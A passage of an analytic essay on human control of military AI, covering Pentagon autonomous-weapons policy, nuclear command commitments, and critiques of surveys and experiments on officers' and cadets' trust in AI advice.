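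A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). His main worry, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), was that a hasty revision would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allies might then close their bases to American forces, and an enemy who understood this could trick a weapon into causing such an incident.

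Responding to critics, a Pentagon official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not support this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it provides a route for approving such weapons. The official may have meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on, which is a much weaker assurance than most readers would infer.

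Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision and later helped run the West Point experiment, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and so was not very worried about the update. He thought Congress should write the human role into law.

Other proposals address the directive's exclusion of systems that are not weapons. A program that finds and recommends targets can fall outside the directive even though the missile that hits them is covered. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. In June the Senate's draft defense bill proposed a simpler solution, a ban on planning attacks with AI unless the process includes "appropriate levels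 of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive, and neither document defines it.

How well the rules work also depends on whether anyone has time to apply them. In October 2026 Congress's auditors reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 officials the auditors surveyed did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so this does not prove that anyone broke the directive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command in operation by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm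 up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Three American statements on nuclear weapons are stricter than the directive, though each covers a different part of the problem.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defense act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions.

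"Informing" is the most important word in the posture review, because the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 arose while computers were informing commanders, before anybody decided or executed anything. Of the three texts, only the posture review covered that stage. The Lima statement covers only the decision, and the principle in the defense act covers only the execution. A president who alone decided to launch, based on a false picture that no officer had checked, would satisfy both. Even the posture review's rule has a limit, since a person in the loop is a weak safeguard without a good procedure for acting on doubt, as Podvig argued from the June 1980 alarms.

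These commitments are not equally durable. The Lima statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. An administration can abandon its own posture review whenever it wants. In October 2024 the Biden White House also issued a framework on AI in national security that forbade agencies to remove the human from these nuclear steps. The memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the framework's parent document "and associated guidance", which appears to include that ban. The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but it ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, either of which could restore the ban. The policy in the defense act is still law. The Senate's draft bill would go further and forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but as of June it had not reached the floor.

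### Someone who can answer for the shot

The professional case for keeping such decisions with commanders begins with responsibility. The law of war requires whoever attacks to judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If a machine makes that judgment, the argument goes, people may be killed unlawfully and a court-martial would have no one to try.

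Commanders already answer for other people's decisions, as a Navy captain does when a subordinate runs the ship aground. In the same way, an officer who releases an autonomous weapon has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, and can answer for that choice. The argument that someone must be responsible for a weapon's use therefore supports putting a named person in charge of it, but does not by itself require that person to approve every shot.

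The directive requires the person to be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* raises the hard case of a weapon that keeps learning after testers have certified it. The weapon may behave in combat in ways the commander didn't know about, and an enemy can feed it misleading data. The directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially, but a weapon that changes a little every day might never change enough on any one day to trigger a review.

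The wrong person can also be held responsible. Hawley thought this happened when an Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director. Putting a person in the loop gives the service somebody to blame, which is unfair if that person had no real chance to spot the machine's mistake.

### What the commander knows

A second argument appeals to experience and often draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. Clausewitz held that commanders act in uncertainty, on reports that are often false or contradictory, and that many small accidents, which he called friction, upset their plans. Besides calculation, a good commander needs *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation, and the nerve to act on it. Officers who use the argument today add that an officer can recognize a situation that no data set contains,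 including the past data from which a model has learned.

Some of the evidence supports keeping a human in the decision. On *Biddle* in 1972, Lieutenant Muse found the attackers by asking the radio listeners whether they had heard anything odd. On *Sides* in 1988, an officer judged that Flight 655 was no threat, partly because he knew what F-14s could do to ships. But recent experience had taught the crew of *Vincennes* to expect an attack, and they shot the airliner down. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment, opening with a Ranger platoon 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, but as its title indicates, experienced people also shoot the wrong people.

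In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, set out two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had long practice with clear feedback. A firefighting commander may meet both conditions, but few air-defense officers have seen a real attack, and peacetime exercises often teach them how the drills are scripted. Their intuition about a strange track may be less reliable than their confidence suggests.

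Clausewitz's commander looked at the field, or at least heard from people who had. An officer at a console sees information that sensors and programs have already sorted. The officer's judgment helps mainly when it draws on information the machine did not have, such as a radio call. The claim that models lack a commander's judgment is about the models of a particular year, so an officer who relies on it has to keep testing whether it still holds.

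### Whether human control is the right demand

In *Trust in AI* (2022), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, Balis and O'Neill argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is "no longer an adequate response". They say AI will enter so many of the activities that lead up to a decision that controlling the technology more tightly will not prevent misuse. By the time a commander approves an attack, software may have chosen which reports to show, summarized them and ranked the options. The captains of 1962 had the same problem when they kept the firing key but got their picture of the sky from a computer.

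One proposed remedy is to change the armed forces so that commanders learn enough about AI systems to work with them and challenge them. Training and careers would prepare people for this, and headquarters would change in size, location and membership. Officers would also practice with the systems and experiment during exercises.

The paper is right that a final approval cannot repair a misleading picture. But it says it is not directly concerned with ethics or law, so it does not answer the argument from responsibility. An armed force could adopt all the paper's reforms and still need to name the person who answers for an attack. The paper also builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defense technology company that has something to gain if armed forces become more comfortable with AI.

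Hawley's objection is harder to answer, because it applies to the control that officers already have. He argues that an untrained supervisor controls nothing. If a system presents 100 targets, five of them wrong, and the operator approves them all, the same five mistakes happen as in automatic mode, but the record shows a human decision behind each one. The directive addresses this by requiring the services to certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in exercising judgment. Attending a course could satisfy that requirement, but a simulator test that included some wrongly labeled targets would catch an operator who approves everything.

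## What senior American officers said in a 2023 survey experiment

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons came mainly from civilians, but in October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who taught at the Army War College, asked officers what would make them trust a machine. He surveyed students at his own college in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. The military draws its future generals and admirals from these classes. Most respondents were 36 to 55 years old.

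### Nine features in random combinations

Officers asked only whether they trust artificial intelligence will each imagine a different machine, so *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes the technology to them. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength. The officer then read nine descriptions of the technology and rated it after each one, from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Each description gave nine features of the technology and its results, which software chose at random.

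Researchers call this a conjoint experiment, and they use it to separate the effects of features that people judge together. In an invented example, an officer rates a precise machine 5 with human supervision and 4 without it, and an imprecise machine 3 with supervision and 2 without it. The precise machines average 4.5 and the imprecise ones 2.5, so precision adds two points. The supervised machines average 4 and the unsupervised ones 3, so supervision adds one.

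Nine features produce thousands of combinations, too many for anyone to rate, so the officers rate a random selection. Across hundreds of ratings, the precise machines will be about as lethal, closely supervised and tightly regulated as the imprecise ones, so a gap between their average ratings is probably due to precision.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, Lushenko put the sample at nearly 100 officers, who produced more than 800 ratings. He converted the scale to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 corresponds to the neutral 3 on the original scale. The main averages were as follows:

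| Feature | How it varied | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | 0.59, 0.62 and 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Manual, shared with a human, or full | 0.68 when shared, 0.59 when full |
| Purpose | Strikes or non-lethal tasks | About 0.61 for strikes, 0.66 for protection, 0.68 for collecting intelligence |
| Regulation | None, American or international | About 0.58, then 0.66 and 0.67 |
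| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 upward | About 0.78 at the fewest, 0.47 at the most |
| US soldiers saved | From 0–2 upward | 0.58 at the fewest |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | 0.67 when high |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | About 0.65 for each |
| Other countries using it | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia | About 0.65 for each |

(The figures for strikes, no regulation and the fewest civilian casualties come from combining Lushenko's averages with his estimates of each feature's effect.)

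### What the officers wanted from a machine

Moving from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable, a level Patriot crews fell well short of in 2003.

Full autonomy lowered the officers' trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine, and by 0.12 when the task was a strike. The officers also trusted a manually operated system less than a shared one. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but conceded that AI was a big part of the future.

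Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, at 0.31, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale. Officers did not necessarily care three times as much about civilians as about precision, because the size of an effect depends on how widely a feature varies across the scenarios. Casualties ranged from almost none to what one officer described as one or two thousand, while precision never fell below "moderate". If some scenarios had included a machine that usually hit the wrong target, precision might have had a much larger effect.

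Several officers weighed civilian casualties against American soldiers saved. One would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Others may have accepted fewer, since trust fell once casualties passed 20 to 22, no matter how much the system contributed to the mission.

International regulation, which Lushenko emphasizes, raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. American regulation raised it almost as much, and the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that officers wanted some outside rules. One officer did prefer international oversight, saying it would make sure the technology complied with international law rather than only American law.

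Officers who supported congressional approval of military AI also tended to trust it more, though Lushenko's estimate of this link is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Because the link is between two opinions, it does not show that a vote in Congress would change anyone's trust.

Officers' trust did not clearly depend on the kind of platform or on which other countries used the technology. Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more if China or Russia had it too. Some instead said they felt less confident, and one reasoned that China might have developed ways to defeat a system it already used.

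Nearly all of these averages are above 0.5, the middle of the scale. Even full autonomy averaged 0.59, and the only average in the table below 0.5 was 0.47, for the highest civilian casualties. Lushenko wrote for the Modern War Institute that service members "question the merits" of working with such machines, which sounds more negative than his results. The officers trusted a machine more when it was accurate, supervised and regulated.

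The averages themselves mean less than the differences between them, because the averages depend on which scenarios the software could produce. If most scenarios had involved mass civilian casualties, the same officers' averages for every other feature would have been lower.

### What the ratings leave out

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected. Several features in his survey have little to do with reliability. A weapon can perform as its designers promised and still kill 200 civilians, and an officer who gives it a trust rating of 1 is probably objecting to the deaths. Regulation does not make a sensor more accurate, though an officer might take it as a sign that someone had tested the system. The ratings therefore reflect moral approval as well as trust.

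The scenarios also told officers how many civilians the technology had harmed and how many soldiers it had saved. Trust matters most before those outcomes are known, and Captain Rogers on *Vincennes* did not have this information when he fired. The survey is therefore better evidence of what officers would want from a system before buying it than of how they would treat its advice in combat. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and that some of the random combinations were unrealistic, such as a message-relay system causing civilian casualties.

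The ratings also cannot show whether an officer would use a machine's advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets decide whether to shoot in simulated scenes. Labels made to look like an AI's had no detectable effect on their decisions.

Fewer than 100 officers took part in Lushenko's survey, each rating nine scenarios. The repeated ratings made the estimates more precise, and he accounted for the tendency of one person's ratings to be alike. Still, the roughly 800 ratings reflect the opinions of fewer than 100 people. He described the officers as a convenience sample, meaning people he could readily reach, and said they did not represent the US military or even the Army and Navy. They may also have known that the survey came from a fellow officer on the faculty,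 although their answers were anonymous.

Some of his checks were reassuring. He registered his plan in advance and tested whether respondents were paying attention. He also showed them one scenario before and after the main task, and their two answers matched 87 percent of the time.

In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the machines more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, especially if those machines contributed a lot to the mission. The cadets were both younger and less experienced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of age from that of experience.

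### From the battlefield to the war room

The conclusions of the 2026 article concern "strategic-level decision-making", such as a government's deliberations in a crisis. But the survey scenario described an Army technology that operated on the ground, in the air or in space during a war that had already begun, and that might carry out strikes. An officer reading this would most likely picture a drone or a targeting system rather than an adviser to the president. In January 2024, Lushenko himself had presented the same survey as a study of trust "on the battlefield".

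He defends the step by arguing that senior officers connect tactics to strategy in their work and so probably judge AI by similar standards at every level. He suggests that researchers who disagree could repeat the experiment with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

Lushenko's other experiment at the two colleges that month, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), is a reason to disagree. He assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about an AI technology used for either battlefield or strategic decisions and overseen by either people or machines. The fifth read a baseline scenario that specified neither the type of decision nor the overseer. Each officer then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

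Trust in strategic AI was 18.8 percent lower than in the baseline group when machines oversaw it, and 10.5 percent lower when people did. By one of his two tests, only the first drop was statistically significant. So officers' judgments of AI did seem to depend on the level at which it worked, and the averages from the 2026 article may be too high for an AI that helps plan a war.

The survey is therefore good evidence about battlefield systems and, at best, a guess about the war room.

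### Supporting a system without trusting it

Lushenko's best-known finding is that officers supported AI that makes battlefield decisions under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Their support was about 6.5 percent above the baseline, and the gap between support and trust was statistically significant. He calls this a "trust paradox". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), which published the article, advertised it as "troubling evidence from the US military".

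He suggests that officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it, which their leaders consider essential for beating a strong enemy. The officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they don't like.

It can be sensible to support a machine one doubts, as the Army did when it kept Patriot's automatic mode for ballistic missiles after 2003. An officer might also support a new system to have it tested, or because an enemy already has one. The doubt matters if it affects how the force uses the machine, for instance by limiting its targets or adding a second sensor, but a survey of opinions cannot show whether it does.

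The headline also goes slightly beyond the data, because a gap between average trust and average support does not show how many officers approved of a system they distrusted. If every officer rated trust at 3 and support at 4, the gap would be a full point, but no officer would have expressed distrust.

Lushenko also asks whether officers might support giving nuclear command to battlefield AI that they did not trust. He admits that the idea may seem outlandish and says it needs far more testing. His descriptions of the four kinds of AI include nothing specific about nuclear weapons, so the results are not evidence that officers would support this.

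Officers with more education trusted AI less. Those who thought that other countries' use of AI forced the United States to adopt it trusted it more. In the other experiment, telling officers which countries used the technology did not increase their trust. The two results are compatible, since people who already like a technology may also be quicker to worry about falling behind in it.

### Ground controllers and drones

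An earlier survey had found much firmer reluctance, though it asked about drones flown by human pilots. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked about 450 American troops who direct air strikes from the ground, or help to do so, whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations. The full study was published in 2019, and Lushenko summarizes it as finding that the troops preferred crewed aircraft when soldiers on the ground were under fire.

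In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. They tried to find out how much confidence it takes to produce trust but could not, possibly because confidence was still too low.

They also looked for signs that experience changed people's minds:

- Troops who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan had much the same preferences as those who had not.
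- Having directed an armed drone in combat made no significant difference either.
- On average, only 20 percent of the strikes and other flights that respondents had controlled involved drones. Those with a higher share liked drones slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance.
- Respondents had met the crew of a crewed aircraft beforehand 12 percent of the time, and a drone's crew 6 percent of the time. Among those who had more contact than average with drone crews, the share preferring drones doubled, though this too fell short of statistical significance.

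The last result suggests that some of the distrust was of strangers. A controller under fire may want to know that the person dropping the bomb understands the situation, and this is harder for a pilot to show from thousands of miles away without ever having met the troops. An AI system might have the same difficulty, but we can't tell from a survey about human pilots.

Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected in War on the Rocks that none of the people quoted in an earlier article on the survey had mentioned experience with drones. They thought limited experience might explain a skewed view of drone crews. Macdonald and Schneider replied that they were studying why troops held these views, not whether the views were right. That is a fair answer for their purposes, but it leaves open whether the troops' distrust was justified.

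CNAS (2018) describes the "soda straw" problem, in which a drone's crew sees sharp video of a small area but little of what surrounds it. In a confused fight, that can lead to fratricide. The article treats the problem as a reason to build better drones.

The preference may not have lasted. Another article in War on the Rocks cited a unit commander's description of endless demand for drones to support ground troops in the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa, although other aircraft were available. Asking for a drone counts as trust under Macdonald and Schneider's definition. The description came from an Air Force news release, which was unlikely to include complaints, but it records what troops asked for, while the survey recorded what they said they would prefer. The survey also used a snowball sample, in which participants help recruit others, so it may have overrepresented people who knew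 each other and shared opinions.

### Officers in Britain and Finland

Lushenko argues that his findings may hold in other countries, but the British study he cites as support is a poor match because it did not measure trust in AI. In *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) held focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel about the ethics of human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push a person's body or mind beyond its normal abilities. The participants judged principles such as informed consent, privacy and human dignity. Some of these principles, like respect for international law, overlap with what the American officers wanted.

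Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. Of those invited, 69 percent replied, giving 134 responses, and most of the officers had served for ten to fifteen years. They agreed or disagreed with fixed statements and could explain their answers, but were not given random scenarios.

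The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved in the decisions. Many said AI should not decide on lethal force and that a human must be responsible for it. Some thought AI could give orders to other machines but not to soldiers. Others would let it give an order when there was only one realistic option. Turunen and Keinonen describe the officers' condition for supporting AI both as a human "on the loop" and as a human "in the loop". The difference matters because a person on the loop may only be able to stop a machine that is already acting.

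One statement was about whether an officer could rely directly on an operational picture produced by AI, which Lushenko's experiment did not cover. The Naval Tactical Data System gave captains an earlier form of this picture in the 1960s. Many of the Finns would trust the picture if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some expected the system to make fewer mistakes than a person. Others wanted a human to interpret the picture, or said they did not fully trust such systems yet.

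The biggest change between the two years concerned a proposal to limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. In autumn 2025 most of the written answers favored using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that limits would give an advantage to adversaries who ignored them. The Finns were told to assume that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved something similar, so their answers do not show how much they would worry about regulation. The 2023 and 2025 classes also had different people in them, which may explain some of the change.

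## What West Point cadets did with a machine's advice in 2025

The American and Finnish surveys asked officers for their opinions of mostly hypothetical machines. In May 2025, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Samotin gave West Point cadets a task and an adviser, and recorded whether the cadets took the advice. Kahn and colleagues published the results a year later and concluded that cadets are "better calibrated" in their views of AI than young civilians. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, but the case for better calibration is weaker than that result suggests.

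### One trial

The task was to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or an enemy. Participants had a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of their tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and told them at once whether they were right. Ten timed rounds followed, each of which went like this:

1. The participant saw a picture of an aircraft with some features obscured, and had 10 or 7 seconds to call it friendly or enemy.
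2. The participant then received advice, supposedly from a teammate, which was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The description of this adviser said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained.
3. With a reminder of the first answer on the screen, the participant kept it or changed it.

In about one in nine rounds, participants learned instead that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The last five rounds were harder because one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture.

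The researchers randomly assigned the type of adviser, its description and whether its advice was correct. Half of the possible combinations had wrong advice, so the adviser was right about half the time, and an "extensively tested" one was no more accurate than a beginner. Participants could judge the adviser only by its description.

### The 9,000 adults who did it first

Horowitz and Kahn had already run this experiment on the general public in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, using a short quiz and questions about what the person had heard of and used.

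People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from a machine, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overestimate what they know. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little are overconfident, and those who know a lot understand its limits.

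The explanation is plausible, but the curve measures how often people changed their minds, whether or not the advice was right, so a higher rate isn't necessarily overreliance. Horowitz and Kahn did find that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. The falling end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the answers came from participants who scored below about 0.31.

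People who got every practice round right changed their answer on a machine's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right. People were most likely to follow a human adviser who had been extensively tested, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred a machine to a human.

### What the cadets did

The director of a required international relations course at West Point invited all 529 cadets taking it by email to complete a survey for bonus credit worth 0.1 percent of the course. Of these, 236 finished it, typically in about 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

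The cadets changed their answers roughly 60 percent as often as the public did, by either of the two sets of figures in the paper. Its summary tables put the rate at 14 percent of rounds with advice for cadets and 23 percent for the public. Its main text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent and does not explain why the two sets differ.

Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time for an extensively tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in training. They changed it almost as often for a human adviser as for a machine (6.1 against 6.5 percent). Neither distinction had a significant effect on the 702 young civilians.

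Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds with a machine adviser, where participants could check the advice against the guide. They counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. They rejected right advice in 44.4 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for the public, a difference that could be due to chance.

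### Percentages of what?

These are shares of all the trials compared, including those in which a given error was impossible. For example, a cadet cannot follow wrong advice when the advice is right. A commander would probably want to know how often cadets follow the machine when it is wrong, and the 3.9 percent does not measure that.

The cadets had 516 trials and the public 1,592, or 2,108 altogether. A later statistical analysis used 870 trials with wrong advice. If those were all the wrong-advice trials, and both groups got the same proportion, the cadets had about 213 trials with wrong advice and 303 with right advice, and the public had about 657 and 935. Kahn and colleagues did not publish these rough estimates, which are based on the paper's counts.

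The figure of 870 is probably too low, though. Participants followed wrong advice 163 times, which would be 18.7 percent of 870. The same analysis estimates the rate at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, and the combined rate can't be higher than both. The analysis must have left out some trials, most likely because the participant had no score for trust in AI, which it needed. Another way to estimate the number is to assume that half of all the trials had wrong advice, as the random design implies.

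| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, if there were 870 | 9% | 22% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, if they were half of the total | 8% | 18% |
| "Rejected" right advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of right-advice trials, if 870 had wrong advice | 76% | 77% |
| Share of right-advice trials, if they were half of the total | 89% | 90% |

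The assumption of half fits the published estimates almost exactly. On that assumption, cadets followed the machine's wrong advice about one time in 12, and the public did so between one time in six and one time in five. The difference is real, although it is based on only 20 cases of a cadet following wrong advice.

### Did they really reject nine-tenths of the right advice?

The bottom row of the table is hard to believe. If people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten, advice would rarely help them.

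The likely explanation is that the count of algorithm aversion includes people who agreed with the machine. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But with two possible answers and an adviser that is right half the time at random, the advice should contradict the first answer in about half the trials, however good the participant is. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions had a machine adviser, so about 524 trials had machine advice and about 262 of those should have involved a disagreement. The paper reports 516 trials, nearly all of those with machine advice. So a cadet who answered "friendly", got the same answer from the machine and kept it seems to have counted as averse to algorithms.

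This affects the comparison between the cadets and the public, because a more skilled group will agree with right advice more often, and each agreement adds to its apparent aversion. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were in the practice rounds, then about 200 of their 229 "rejections" were agreements, and they rejected only about half of the right advice that contradicted them. The public got 52 percent right in practice, and by the same calculation they rejected about four-fifths of such advice. These two figures are too rough to rely on, since the practice rounds had no time limit and small changes in the assumptions shift the results a lot. But the equal overall rates may hide a difference in the cadets' favor, and Kahn and colleagues' finding that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to automation bias is in doubt until someone recounts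 the trials.

### Better calibrated, or better at aircraft?

The practice scores are the most obvious problem for the claim about calibration. With two possible answers, 52 percent is about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing loses little by switching to the adviser's answer, while a cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a good reason to ignore the machine. The cadets may have known their aircraft better or tried harder.

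Kahn and colleagues accounted for this by adjusting their analysis of the 870 trials for practice scores, age, sex, and background and beliefs about AI. Cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice, and practice scores made no significant difference. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because five questions with two possible answers each are a crude measure of skill.

The same analysis also counts against the researchers' preferred explanation, which is that West Point's teaching about AI made the cadets more discerning. The cadets did know more about AI, with 33 of the 236 answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with only 25 of the roughly 9,000 adults. But neither background in AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets took less of the advice than the public did, even though their average trust score was slightly higher (0.61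 against 0.59). Something about being a cadet helped, but it could as easily be selective admission or general military training as lessons on AI. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the finding, since nobody in the experiment received any training that others did not.

The word "calibrated" raises a separate difficulty, because the machine was only as accurate as a coin toss. Calibrated trust would have meant ignoring it, and the cadets came closer to doing so. But they also listened more to advisers described as extensively tested, which were no more accurate than the rest. Taking a test record seriously is a good habit in an officer, but the study would have given better evidence of calibration if the tested advisers had been more accurate and participants had been able to watch them succeed and fail.

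The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter, because recognizing a wing shape takes no knowledge of technology and most people's understanding of AI had changed little. They also write that greater exposure to AI since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores. Civilians of the same age would have had that exposure too. Horowitz and Kahn's curve implies that it could have made them more or less likely to follow a machine, depending on where they started, so it is hard to say which way the gap biases the result. The civilians came from nine countries, so most of them were probably not American. Surveying American students in the same month as the cadets would have settled both points cheaply.

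The experiment did not measure distrust directly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a person who keeps an answer may distrust the adviser or just feel sure of the answer. They also could not test for errors of omission, because nobody could change an answer without first getting advice.

### Cadets and commanders

The cadets were about 23 years old on average and had not yet been commissioned. Kahn and colleagues defend the choice of cadets by noting that many of the Army's future leaders come from West Point. The results are therefore more relevant to the commanders of the 2040s than to today's. In Lushenko's survey, trainee officers trusted machines more than senior officers did, so a colonel might have rejected more of the advice, both right and wrong.

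Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The paper recommends repeating the experiment with sergeants, other services, and mid- and late-career officers. Raising the stakes would also help, because cadets lost nothing by misidentifying an aircraft in this survey, while the crews of *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had to decide while believing that they were about to be hit.

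### Tests with other forces

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Australian researchers had tried something similar in 2024, in the experiments where a machine's labels did not affect 81 trainee officers' decisions to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe the method in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each participant acted as the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon covering soldiers at a checkpoint. In 12 video clips, a person appeared and produced a weapon or something harmless, while the screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or no label.

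The first 54 participants ignored the labels, and the researchers suspected that the videos were too clear for the labels to be needed. They darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 people, but the labels still had no significant effect. Participants often shot at a person holding an oddly shaped camera, a mistake that a good label should prevent. They tended to approve of labels that agreed with them and blame those that did not, and they were very confident even when they were wrong. With only 27 people in the blurred version, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect, but they found no sign that participants obeyed the machine.

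In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, according to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, an AI system drew up plans in less than a minute and 97 percent of them were viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The trial compared the quality of the plans, but it did not show whether planners could pick out the AI's bad 3 percent without also rejecting good plans.

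In the largest recent experiment, 2,015 Israeli military personnel made strike decisions using a replica of a real targeting system. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the study, *Black Box Warfare*, online in July 2026. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, run with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In that account, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, but giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

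The West Point cadets had treated human and machine advisers alike. The Israelis did not, perhaps because they were considering strikes that would kill civilians, while the cadets were labeling pictures of aircraft. Aversion also means different things in the two studies. The cadets' task had a right answer, so rejecting good advice was an error. The decision to strike has no such answer, and a person who wants more than a machine's recommendation before approving it may be acting properly. The Israelis' reluctance disappeared when they could see more of the evidence, which suggests that they were judging the information and had no fixed dislike of machines.

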